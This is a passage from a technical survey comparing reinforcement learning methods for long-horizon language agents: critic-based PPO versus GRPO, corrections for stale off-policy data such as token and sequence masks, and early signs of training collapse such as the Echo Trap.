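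Both methods depend on attempts passing through the same states. That happens often in a household simulator with a few rooms and objects. Two coding attempts rarely have identical files, processes and histories after the first few edits, so most step-level groups would contain only one action, with nothing to compare it to. Grouping similar states would produce more comparisons, but some differences in reward would then come from the states instead of the actions. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* rejects both anchor-state methods and GRPO on the grounds that their credit assignment is too coarse and their gradients are too noisy.

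*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) keeps the group of attempts but averages their rewards differently. At each token position, attempts whose gradients have accumulated more noise since the start get more weight in the baseline. For example, if one attempt succeeds with reward 1 and another fails with reward 0, giving the success three times the weight raises the baseline from 0.5 to 0.75. This weighting minimizes the variance of the gradient under the conditions of the paper's theorem, but it does not identify which action deserved the reward.

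### Why noise grows with the horizon

*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, which Wei and colleagues published in November 2026, is the broadest comparison of PPO and GRPO so far. Its theory begins with the simplest policy gradient for one attempt with H actions and a final reward R between 0 and 1:

$$\hat g=R\sum_{t=1}^{H}X_t,\qquad X_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Whatever happened earlier, X averages to zero over the actions the policy might take next. The product of X at two different steps therefore also averages to zero, because the earlier X is already fixed when the policy chooses the later action. Squaring the sum leaves only the terms that pair each step with itself:

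$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\sum_{t=1}^{H}X_t\right\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2\le CH$$

Here C is an upper limit on the average squared length of X at any step. The sum behaves like a random walk, where the average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps. Multiplying by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot make it longer, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)\le CH$$

In a longer attempt, the same reward multiplies more random terms in the gradient estimate. With rewards at every step, the total reward could also grow with the attempt's length H, and the corresponding bound would grow as H³.

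How much this hurts depends on the size of the signal. The *noise scale*, ν, divides the variance of a one-attempt estimate by the squared length of the average gradient:

$$\nu=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}$$

The noise scale also grows at most in proportion to the horizon, unless the true gradient shrinks as attempts get longer, in which case the noise scale can grow faster.

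Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale on two simulated control tasks that give a reward only at the end. The policy swings up a pole with one motor in Pendulum and controls six joints of a running figure in HalfCheetah.

| Actions per attempt | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

When the horizon grew 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale grew about 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah. This growth looks close to proportional over the whole range but was very uneven within it. The noise scale grew about 34-fold in Pendulum and 14-fold in HalfCheetah between 5 and 25 actions, then only about 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold between 25 and 200. The variance of the simple estimate fits the theory better. In HalfCheetah it grew about 42-fold, in nearly constant proportion to the horizon.

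The growth in the table is uneven, so it may not extrapolate to agents with hundreds of turns. The proof also covers only the simple estimate, without GRPO's group baseline, PPO's bootstrapping or an average over attempts of different lengths.

### Alignment and the crossover

A critic can reduce the noise scale, but its errors can also turn the average gradient away from the true gradient. *Alignment*, c, is the cosine of the angle between these two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

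For a batch of B attempts, the cosine between the gradient that training actually uses and the true gradient is, on average, about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

When B equals the noise scale, this is 71% of c. A larger batch brings it closer to c but never above c. Wei and colleagues focus on direction because the gradient's length has little effect on the updates made by popular optimizers such as AdamW.

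Suppose PPO has lower alignment than GRPO but also a lower noise scale. Setting their two cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO. With the subscript P for PPO and G for GRPO, it is

$$B^*=\frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G-c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2-c_P^2}$$

As an invented example, let PPO have an alignment of 0.80 and a noise scale of 500, and GRPO an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 4,000. Then

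$$B^*=\frac{0.64\times4000-0.9025\times500}{0.9025-0.64}\approx8{,}033$$

| Attempts per update | PPO's cosine | GRPO's cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 8,033 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

With 128 attempts, PPO's gradient is much closer to the true direction despite its bias. By 65,536 attempts, most of the noise has averaged out and PPO is near its limit of 0.80.

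The crossover is very sensitive to alignment. If PPO relied less on its critic, its alignment might rise to 0.93 and its noise scale to 1,000, which would move the crossover to about 68,000 attempts. Doubling both methods' noise scales would double the crossover, so longer horizons could favour PPO across a wider range of batch sizes.

The cosine formula predicted well in the control tasks. After Wei and colleagues estimated c and ν from large batches, its predictions for smaller batches had a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. The assumption that a critic reduces noise was less reliable. In HalfCheetah, PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

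The formula describes one update from a fixed policy, so it can't guarantee which method will perform better after hundreds of updates. Stale data and adaptive optimizers make it an even weaker guide to the long-run result. Wei and colleagues also didn't test its predicted crossover on language agents.

### More than 1,200 training runs

The training experiments cover a much wider range of batch sizes than earlier comparisons, which usually tested only one. They include 96 runs with language models, but only nine of those are terminal agents:

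| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens, one turn | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Attempts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128, 512 or 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

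GRPO made up to 16 attempts per task, while PPO made one. PPO's λ adapted to the length of the attempt, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A lower α means more bootstrapping. For the language models, Wei and colleagues pretrained the critic and gave it hidden information, such as the reference solution or the grading tests.

They counted a lead only if it exceeded twice the standard error of the difference. In the table below, "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at 256 attempts per update and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means that PPO no longer led from that size onward and the two were tied at the largest size:

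| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
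| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

PPO did best with small batches and long horizons. In Pendulum with heavy bootstrapping, the batch size at which GRPO caught up with PPO rose from 4 attempts per update to 256 and then 65,536 as the horizon grew. Only the horizon changed in this task, so this is the clearest evidence of its effect. One exception is HalfCheetah with α = 0.1, where GRPO caught up at a smaller batch size with 200 actions than with 25, although the 200-action task ended in a tie.

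Bootstrapping may matter less than one would expect from the argument for finer credit assignment. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline alone was therefore enough to get almost all of the benefit.

On mathematics, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 attempts per update and by 1.9 points with 16. GRPO led or tied every PPO variant at 1,024 and 4,096.

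### The terminal agents

The terminal agents are closest to the coding agent in length and type of work. They ran commands in a sandbox and received a reward from hidden tests. These are their average scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite, two sets of command-line tasks, after the last update:

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
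| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

The untrained model scored 18.0%. PPO led by 2.9 to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048 attempts per update. PPO with α = 1.5 and 512 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 2,048.

PPO's advantage in GPU time was also largest at small batches. With 128 attempts per update and α = 0.5, it used an estimated 91 GPU-hours to match GRPO with 512 attempts, which used 342. This leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic. A team training a single agent would have to count all of those hours, so PPO would use about 40% as much GPU time as GRPO, rather than about a quarter. The estimate also omits processor time for the sandboxes, which would add more to the larger batch's total.

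At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched both PPO variants with 18% to 29% less computation. For a team that can run batches this large, the critic mostly just adds computation. A team limited to a few hundred long attempts per update has a good reason to choose PPO.

But each terminal result comes from a single training run, so the standard errors, all below one point, don't capture variation between runs. Both PPO variants led at both smaller batch sizes, which is somewhat reassuring. In the mathematics experiments, the standard errors across three training seeds were also modest, at 0.1 to 1.2 points, although agent results may vary more.

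PPO also used information that GRPO did not, because the critic for the terminal agents received the grading tests and the target state of the sandbox. Hidden information made little difference to accuracy on mathematics, but Wei and colleagues didn't repeat that test with the terminal agents.

The experiments also don't show how horizon alone affects language agents. The mathematics and terminal runs used different models, tasks, update schedules and amounts of stale data, and the terminal agents averaged only 26 to 30 turns, well below their limit of 64. If the noise scales grew in proportion to the number of turns and nothing else changed, a crossover at 2,048 attempts would move to roughly 15,000 for 200-turn agents. However, a critic may get worse at long range, as in ALFWorld and WebShop, where its rankings of actions far from the end were close to random. That would reduce PPO's alignment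 and could lower the crossover again.

Runs of 200 updates are also too short to reveal much about stability. All nine terminal agents finished well above the untrained model, but most of Search-R1's collapses came after step 200.

### Single answers and tool use

Bai and colleagues also found that the better method depended on the task. The table gives the average accuracy of their mathematics models on three years of AIME problems after 500 steps, including those trained with Li2SAO, which switches from groups to a critic:

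| Method | Single response | Python tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| SAO with a cold critic | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Li2SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% |

With single responses, GRPO was 9.9 points ahead of the cold-critic version at step 100 and 11.1 points ahead at step 200, before its lead shrank to 1.7. With the Python tool, GRPO was 6.0 points ahead at step 100 but finished 1.4 points behind.

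Bai and colleagues argue that a tool-using attempt contains separate decisions for the critic to distinguish, such as a good plan, a useful tool call and a later mistake. A single mathematics solution has less of this structure, so a group average is nearly as informative as a critic. This fits the results of Wei and colleagues, in which GRPO needed larger batches to match lightly bootstrapped PPO on terminal tasks than on mathematics.

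The final differences are small, however. A lead of 1.4 points is about one problem out of 90, although the cold-critic version was ahead in each of the three years. Training on the two tasks also started from different models, since the tool-using model had already learned from examples of tool use.

Li2SAO's results suggest that much of GRPO's lead on single responses came from the untrained critic, not from the type of task. Once the critic had learned alongside a policy trained on group comparisons, the critic-based method scored 3.4 points higher than GRPO on single responses and 2.8 points higher with the Python tool.

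## Limiting each policy update when the data are stale

Training software uses a critic or a group average to judge an attempt by what the policy could do when it made the attempt. By the time the software trains on that attempt, the policy has often changed, making the data *stale*, or off-policy. OpenAI Five kept its data fresh by sending short segments, but a coding agent can't, so its training software has to correct for stale data or discard some of it.

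### Where the differences come from

In synchronous training, the policy stops changing while it generates a batch, and the system waits for the slowest attempt. Asynchronous training runs generation and updates at the same time. In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this cut each training step from 411 seconds to 237 for a mathematics agent with a Python tool, making it about 1.7 times as fast.

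Suppose an attempt at the time-zone bug takes an hour and the policy changes every five minutes. By the time the attempt ends, the policy that generated its first search command is 12 updates old. If the generation software loads new weights as they arrive, about a dozen versions of the policy have generated parts of the same trajectory. The finished attempt may then wait in a queue while training continues. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) treats generation and waiting as separate sources of staleness. Its method, PACE, decides how many attempts to discard based on how full the queue is, and uses staleness to choose which ones.

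Synchronous training also produces some stale data when it splits a large batch into several updates, because the later updates use attempts collected before the earlier ones. *ARLArena* measured the effect by collecting more data before each round of updates while keeping the amount of data in each update fixed. With four times as much data per round, success in ALFWorld fell from 60.8% to 52.7%. On competition mathematics with a Python tool, eight times as much data lowered single-attempt accuracy from 27.0% to 19.5%.

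Even with identical weights, the generation and training programs can compute different probabilities for the same token (the *training-inference mismatch*). Computers round after each addition, and the two programs add the same numbers in different orders and sometimes with different precision. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mismatch can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones the model uses.

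In their example, a token has probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. If the training program computes the higher value, the importance ratio is 900 before any update. If the advantage is also negative, PPO's clip has no effect on this token, so its gradient is 900 times the usual size.

### What a token-by-token limit misses

Small differences can also add up. Suppose each of an attempt's 10,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely since the policy wrote it. Every ratio is 1.001, well inside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the probability of the whole attempt is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

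$$1.001^{10{,}000}\approx e^{9.995}\approx 22{,}000$$

The current policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce this exact attempt as the old one was, and PPO clips nothing.

This example assumes every ratio moves in the same direction. If half the ratios were 1.001 and half were 0.999, the product would be about 0.995. Drift in one direction is plausible after training has reinforced many similar attempts, because those updates raise the probability of most tokens the attempts share.

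To see what PPO leaves out, split the product around one token:

$$\prod_j\rho_j=\left(\prod_{j<t}\rho_j\right)\rho_t\left(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\right)$$

The product over earlier tokens corrects for how often the current policy would reach this point. The product over later tokens corrects for how often it would continue in the same way and get the same reward. PPO's objective uses only the token's own ratio. For a token in the middle of the example, that ratio is 1.001, while the products over earlier and later tokens are each about 148.

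Using the full product would give the right gradient on average, but one attempt could outweigh thousands of others. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the variance of the full product grows exponentially with the horizon. Practical methods therefore accept some bias to limit the variance.

### SAO's two-sided mask

Hou and colleagues still limit each token separately. Earlier asynchronous methods used two ratios, one between the current policy and a saved older copy, and one between that copy and the generation software. When several versions of the policy generate parts of the same attempt, no single saved copy matches all of it. SAO, like GLM-5, therefore divides each token's current probability by the probability stored at generation. This ratio covers both staleness and training-inference mismatch.

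Each token then contributes the following gradient:

$$f(\rho_t)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad f(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho&\text{if }1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}<\rho<1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Hou and colleagues used a range of 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding. PPO's clip can also be written as a mask, as Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, but it is one-sided. It removes a token only when the update would push that token's ratio further out of range:

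| Advantage | Ratio | PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | SAO, range 0.7 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 1.4 | Drops the token | Keeps it |
| Negative | 1.4 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Positive | 0.6 | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Negative | 0.6 | Drops it | Drops it |
| Positive | 900 | Drops it | Drops it |
| Negative | 900 | Keeps it, with 900 times the usual weight | Drops it |

SAO's range is wide, especially at the top, so a token can still have almost six times the usual weight. SAO protects the update mainly by excluding every token outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage.

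The mask made a large difference in training on mathematics with a Python tool, where attempts could run to 128,000 tokens. For the runs that collapsed, the table gives the last valid score:

| Method | Limit on the ratio | Course of training | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | One-sided clip | Collapsed near step 160 | 84.2% |
| VAPO | One-sided clip | Collapsed near step 90 | 91.3% |
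| GRPO with SAO's mask | Two-sided mask | Stable | 93.5% |
| SAO | Two-sided mask | Stable for about 1,000 steps | 97.3% |

VAPO's clip removed almost no tokens before the collapse, as one would expect if small differences were adding up. But SAO's mask would not remove tokens with small differences either, because a ratio of 1.001 is also inside its range. SAO's success therefore suggests that extreme ratios on individual tokens caused most of the instability. However, the comparison with standard GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the two-sided range, because GRPO also used a saved older policy instead of the stored generation probabilities.

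Hou and colleagues also trained coding agents with up to 300 turns per trajectory, but both methods they compared used the mask. These results show that masked training can improve an agent over long trajectories, but not whether training would have collapsed without the mask.

### Stale advantages

Masking did not prevent late failures when Hu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent with several asynchronous methods. Most of the methods collapsed late in training, and a version that combined SAO's mask with ordinary GAE also got sharply worse near the end.

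Their explanation is that the advantage can be stale even when the token's own ratio is close to 1. Suppose an older coding agent found the right file but usually made a bad edit afterwards. Its search command would get a low advantage, although the current policy would probably make a good edit from the same position. COPC keeps SAO's mask and adds the clipped ratios of later tokens to GAE:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}(\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

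If the current policy is more likely to make a later edit than the policy that collected the data, that edit's temporal-difference term counts for more in the advantage of the search. Clipping keeps the weights from becoming extreme but leaves the correction incomplete.

With this change, the search agent remained stable and answered 44.6% of questions correctly, compared with 40.8% for the mask with ordinary GAE. On mathematics with a Python tool, the scores were 50.3% and 48.1%. COPC reached similar final scores on AIME 2025 whether the data were 8 or 64 updates old. These results are encouraging for very stale data, but the tasks were much shorter than a 300-turn coding attempt.

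### Dropping whole responses

Trust Region Masking (ICML 2026) starts from the difference between the improvement PPO's objective predicts from old data and the true improvement. Li, Liu and colleagues bound this difference for a response of T tokens. Let δ be the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies at any token position they could reach.

Each position can add an error that depends on two things: how differently the policies choose the next token, and how far their earlier choices have moved them towards different texts. The classical argument lets the second difference grow in proportion to the number of earlier tokens, so the sum over all positions grows as T². But KL divergence adds up along the text, and the distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. The second difference therefore grows only as the square root of the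 number of earlier tokens, and the sum grows as T to the power 1.5. A third bound uses D, the expected KL divergence summed over the whole response:

$$T(T-1)\,\delta,\qquad \tfrac43\,T^{3/2}\,\delta,\qquad 2T\sqrt{\delta D}$$

The table evaluates these bounds for δ = 0.0001 and D = 0.01, at the response length in their example and at the token limit of the coding agent:

| Bound | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
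| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | 1,677 | About 1.7 million |
| Growing as T to the power 1.5 | 35 | About 3,500 |
| Growing as T | 8.2 | 262 |

The middle bound includes a cap, which reduces its value for the longer response. The bottom row assumes that D stays at 0.01 as the response gets longer. If D instead grew in proportion to the response's length, it would be 0.32 for the longer response, and the bound would be about 1,480.

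Li, Liu and colleagues use a further measure of divergence to lower the bound for 4,096 tokens to 4.1. They call a bound of 1,677 vacuous because the reward cannot exceed 1. A bound of 4.1 is much tighter, but it is still a very weak guarantee because it is also above 1.

All these bounds depend on the worst token, so the method drops a whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. Another version uses the average divergence. Dropped responses contribute nothing to the gradient, but the software still divides by the original batch size.

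Dropping responses doesn't establish the guarantee, because the theorem requires the divergence to be small in every situation the policies could reach. If there is a response to drop, that condition has already failed and the bound doesn't apply. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for removing destructive updates and detecting mismatch. They suggest treating an acceptance rate below 70% as a warning.

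In tests on an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model, both versions trained stably, while ordinary PPO clipping was unstable. Looser thresholds worked only when combined. The successful single-threshold run allowed a divergence of up to 0.05 per token, 500 times the value in the numerical example, so the theory does very little to explain why that run was stable.

A single-token threshold also drops long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold at random, the method drops about 4% of responses with 4,096 tokens but 73% of those with 131,072. Li, Liu and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

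### When averages hide the difference

Averaging the token ratios over the response, commonly with a geometric mean, is less sensitive to length, but it can hide accumulated drift and large changes in opposite directions. In the 10,000-token example, the geometric mean is only 1.001, even though the product is 22,000.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, found a real case in which opposite changes partly cancelled. A response of 8,619 tokens had a geometric-mean score of 1.0025, inside their limit of 1.005. A score that small still implies that the probability of the whole response had changed by a factor of roughly two billion. CARM ignores the direction of each change before averaging:

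$$s=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_t\left|\log\rho_t\right|\right)$$

Ratios of 10 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 1 but a CARM score of 10. The real response scored 1.0248, above CARM's limit of 1.02, so CARM dropped it.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CPPO, which keeps a running total of the divergence at earlier tokens instead of dropping the response. Once the total exceeds an allowance, CPPO sets a stricter limit for later tokens. This can detect slow drift while keeping the useful part of a response. But CPPO always keeps a token if the update would move its ratio back towards 1, so its mask still admits a token with a ratio of 900 and a negative advantage.

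### What drives collapse in *ARLArena*

*ARLArena*, also published at ICML 2026, separates agent training into four parts: averaging the loss, limiting the importance ratio, computing advantages and filtering groups of attempts. It varies these parts in training without a critic, using a 4-billion-parameter model that has already learned from successful examples. The table gives success rates:

| Part changed | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
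| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% |
| Loss average | Equal weight for each turn | 72.6% | 51.3% | 68.7% |
| Ratio limit | SAPO | 25.2% | 52.1% | 30.3% |
| Ratio limit | CISPO | 54.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% |
| Ratio limit | GSPO | 78.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% |
| Advantage | GiGPO | 81.1% | 56.6% | 82.7% |
| Filtering | GRPO without groups of identical rewards | 49.6% | 46.2% | 82.4% |
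| Several | SAMPO | 92.7% | 77.7% | 88.9% |

Collapse was most clearly connected to how the importance ratio was limited. CISPO caps a token's ratio but keeps its gradient, while SAPO gradually reduces the weight of tokens with extreme ratios. Agents trained with either method learned quickly on ALFWorld and then collapsed around step 130.

Most of the damage came from failed attempts whose tokens had already become less likely. PPO's clip stops updates from lowering a token's probability further once the ratio falls below 0.8. CISPO and SAPO can keep lowering it, and because a log-probability has no lower limit, nothing in the objective stops them. The lost probability goes to other tokens, which may be no better.

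Dropping samples with a negative advantage and a low average ratio largely fixed the problem. CISPO's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 54.4% to 78.9%, and SAPO's rose from 25.2% to 76.9%. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model helped SAPO less and made CISPO worse.

GSPO clips a whole sequence based on the geometric mean of its token ratios. But *ARLArena* splits every attempt into turns before training, so a sequence in its experiments is a single turn. Its results support limiting changes turn by turn, but provide little evidence for dropping an entire 200-turn attempt.

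SAMPO combines GSPO's clipping with GiGPO's step-level advantages and removes groups whose attempts all get the same reward. Its average success rate on the three tasks was 86.4%, compared with 68.0% for GRPO. The paper's headline gain of 25.2% is relative to GRPO and comes from an average that mixes task scores with success rates. Like GiGPO, SAMPO relies on repeated states, which limits its use for coding agents.

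### SORL's turn-level ratio

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, also average the token ratios within each turn, but keep PPO's critic and token-level advantages. For a turn with n tokens, their method, SORL, uses

$$\rho_{\text{turn}}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\rho_t\right)^{1/n}$$

Turn-PPO instead uses the product without taking the root. The 100-token turn with a ratio of 1.22 under Turn-PPO has a ratio of 1.002 under SORL, so SORL won't clip it.

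In a failed run with token-level PPO, the ratios varied widely on formatting tokens shortly before the agent stopped producing valid commands. The turn-level ratio made the gradients much smaller, because one unusual token has less influence on an average. Performance still dropped sharply on occasion, when the gradients spiked.

SORL therefore also reduces the whole update when clipping removes a lot of it:

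$$\hat g_{\text{SORL}}=\frac{\hat g}{\max(\lVert C\rVert,1)}$$

C measures what the clipped tokens would have contributed to the update. If its length is 20, the update is divided by 20. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues call this *clipping-triggered normalization*. It is based on the assumption that when clipping is heavy, the rest of the batch is unreliable too.

On two search datasets, averaged over three trials, SORL kept improving while token-level PPO collapsed. In a separate test on one of these datasets, GRPO and GSPO collapsed, but GRPO with the normalization remained stable. That version still used token-level ratios, so its stability came from the smaller updates rather than from a different unit of action.

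GSPO collapsed here but trained stably in *ARLArena*. Cutting attempts into turns may explain part of the difference. *ARLArena* also started from successful examples, penalized movement away from the starting model, and tuned each method until training became stable, while SORL's search agents started from a base model.

### RTPO's fresh continuations

RTPO, published in August 2026, tries to remove the sources of stale data instead of limiting their effects. Li, Cao and colleagues identify three causes of instability and propose a correction for each:

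| Cause | Correction |
| --- | --- |
| Training computes probabilities from a different history than the agent had when it acted | Store and reuse the exact input for each turn |
| One final reward gives every turn the same credit | Compare several continuations from the same point |
| Long attempts come from older policies | Generate those continuations with the current policy |

RTPO records a complete attempt and starts training at its last turn. It restores the environment to just before that turn, generates several alternatives to it and updates the policy from their rewards. It then moves back one turn and repeats. Each alternative runs to the end of the task with the updated policy, so its reward reflects how the current policy would finish.

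An 8-billion-parameter model trained with RTPO averaged 61.7% on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for GRPO and 57.7% for SeeUPO, a turn-level method. The abstract reports these gains of 8 and 4 points as 21.5% and 10.8%, which are percentages of the untrained model's score.

Training on the same history the agent saw when generating may account for much of RTPO's benefit. When all the methods generated and trained with the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, only 1 point above the best alternative. SeeUPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 73.3% in this test, compared with 20.0% in the main experiment, although a full history also gives the agent more information. Storing the exact inputs takes relatively few resources, and a team can do it without adopting the rest of RTPO.

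Li, Cao and colleagues also compared fresh continuations with old ones that had corrected weights. On three benchmarks with long searches, the agent with fresh continuations found 64 of 403 answers, and the agent with old ones found 44. On a fourth benchmark with shorter searches, they found 254 and 261 of 2,096 answers, respectively.

The number of turns RTPO generates grows quickly with the length of the attempt. With seven alternatives at every turn of a 200-turn attempt, it would generate about 141,000 turns if every continuation ran to turn 200, compared with 1,600 for eight ordinary attempts. RTPO would also need a copy of the sandbox from before every turn, which makes the full method hard to use for long coding tasks.

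### Tokens or sequences

Zhang, Lu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of token and sequence masks. They trained with GRPO and averaged each score over three seeds. IcePop is a two-sided token mask similar to SAO's:

| Mask | What it drops | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 9B model | Code, 9B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| IcePop | Tokens | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
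| Trust Region Masking | Responses | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Geometric mean | Responses | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| CARM | Responses | 63.5% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

The token mask did worse than no mask on mathematics but beat Trust Region Masking on code. CARM scored highest in every column. The mathematics result for the token mask conflicts with that of Hou and colleagues, who found that a similar mask kept mathematics training stable and raised GRPO's score. The experiments differ in model, clipping range and the use of tools, so neither shows which kind of mask is better in general.

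Both kinds introduce bias. A token mask ignores changes in the probability of reaching a situation, and it also weakens the argument that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. That argument relies on the probabilities of all possible tokens summing to 1. If K is the set of tokens that the mask keeps, the corresponding sum is

$$\sum_{a\in K}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_{a\in K}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

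The probabilities of the tokens in K don't have to sum to 1, so this gradient is usually not zero. Even a constant error in the advantage can therefore push the policy towards or away from the tokens that the mask keeps. A sequence mask has the same problem with whole responses. It also biases training towards short responses when longer ones are more likely to exceed its threshold.

Sequence masks can discard far more data. In one unfiltered batch of 1,024 responses, the geometric-mean rule kept 355 and CARM kept 161. Such losses may be acceptable when each response is a single mathematics solution, but they would be much harder to accept if each response were a coding attempt with hundreds of program runs. If attempts at the hardest tasks were also the longest, those tasks might disappear from training.

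The methods were also tested at very different lengths. The mask comparison used single responses, *ARLArena* limited changes within individual turns, and SORL's main tests were on search tasks. SAO's token mask is the only one tested on coding agents with up to 300 turns. For a team training at that length, the best-supported starting point is a two-sided token mask, exact records of each input, and the freshest data the budget allows. But a token mask can't detect many small changes in the same direction, so the team would also need to track how far the policy has moved over whole attempts.

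## Recognising collapse while a run is in progress

The distance the policy has moved is one of several quantities that can change before the reward falls. But a measurement that detects one kind of collapse can look normal during another.

### The Echo Trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the first systematic account in *RAGEN*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, FrozenLake and Bandit, and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, for 100 to 200 updates. Attempts had at most five turns. Bandit is a single choice between two options, Dragon and Phoenix. One always gives a reward of 0.15, and the other gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise.

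Before training, the model gave varied reasons for its choice, such as Dragon's association with strength or Phoenix's with speed. By step 150, its answers were nearly all versions of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reason given. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. Training reinforces a phrase that happened to earn a reward, so the phrase becomes more common in the next batch, and training reinforces it again.

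The earliest warning was often a fall in reward spread, the standard deviation of the rewards from repeated attempts at the same task. With PPO on FrozenLake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the agent was still performing well, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point near step 70, and the reward peaked at step 120. On Sokoban, there was no early warning because the spread and the reward fell together near step 10. Gradient spikes came later, at about step 170 on Bandit and 110 on Sokoban, and runs were unlikely to recover after one.

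PPO trained for longer than GRPO before collapsing on Bandit and Sokoban, and it scored higher. GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake, where a move went in the intended direction only a third of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this randomness made values too hard for the critic to estimate. Both methods succeeded on WebShop, where the model earned high rewards from the start.

RAGEN presents the Echo Trap as a problem of multi-turn training, but it also occurs on Bandit, which has only one turn, so long interaction isn't necessary for it. Training only on the tasks whose rewards varied most between attempts helped. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of the data extended the stable period from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse.

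### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Many teams watch for repetition by tracking *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

Entropy is 0 when the policy is certain of the next token. But *RAGEN-2* shows that it can stay high while the agent's reasoning loses its connection to the task, a failure the paper calls *template collapse*. With X for the task input and Z for the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

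$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

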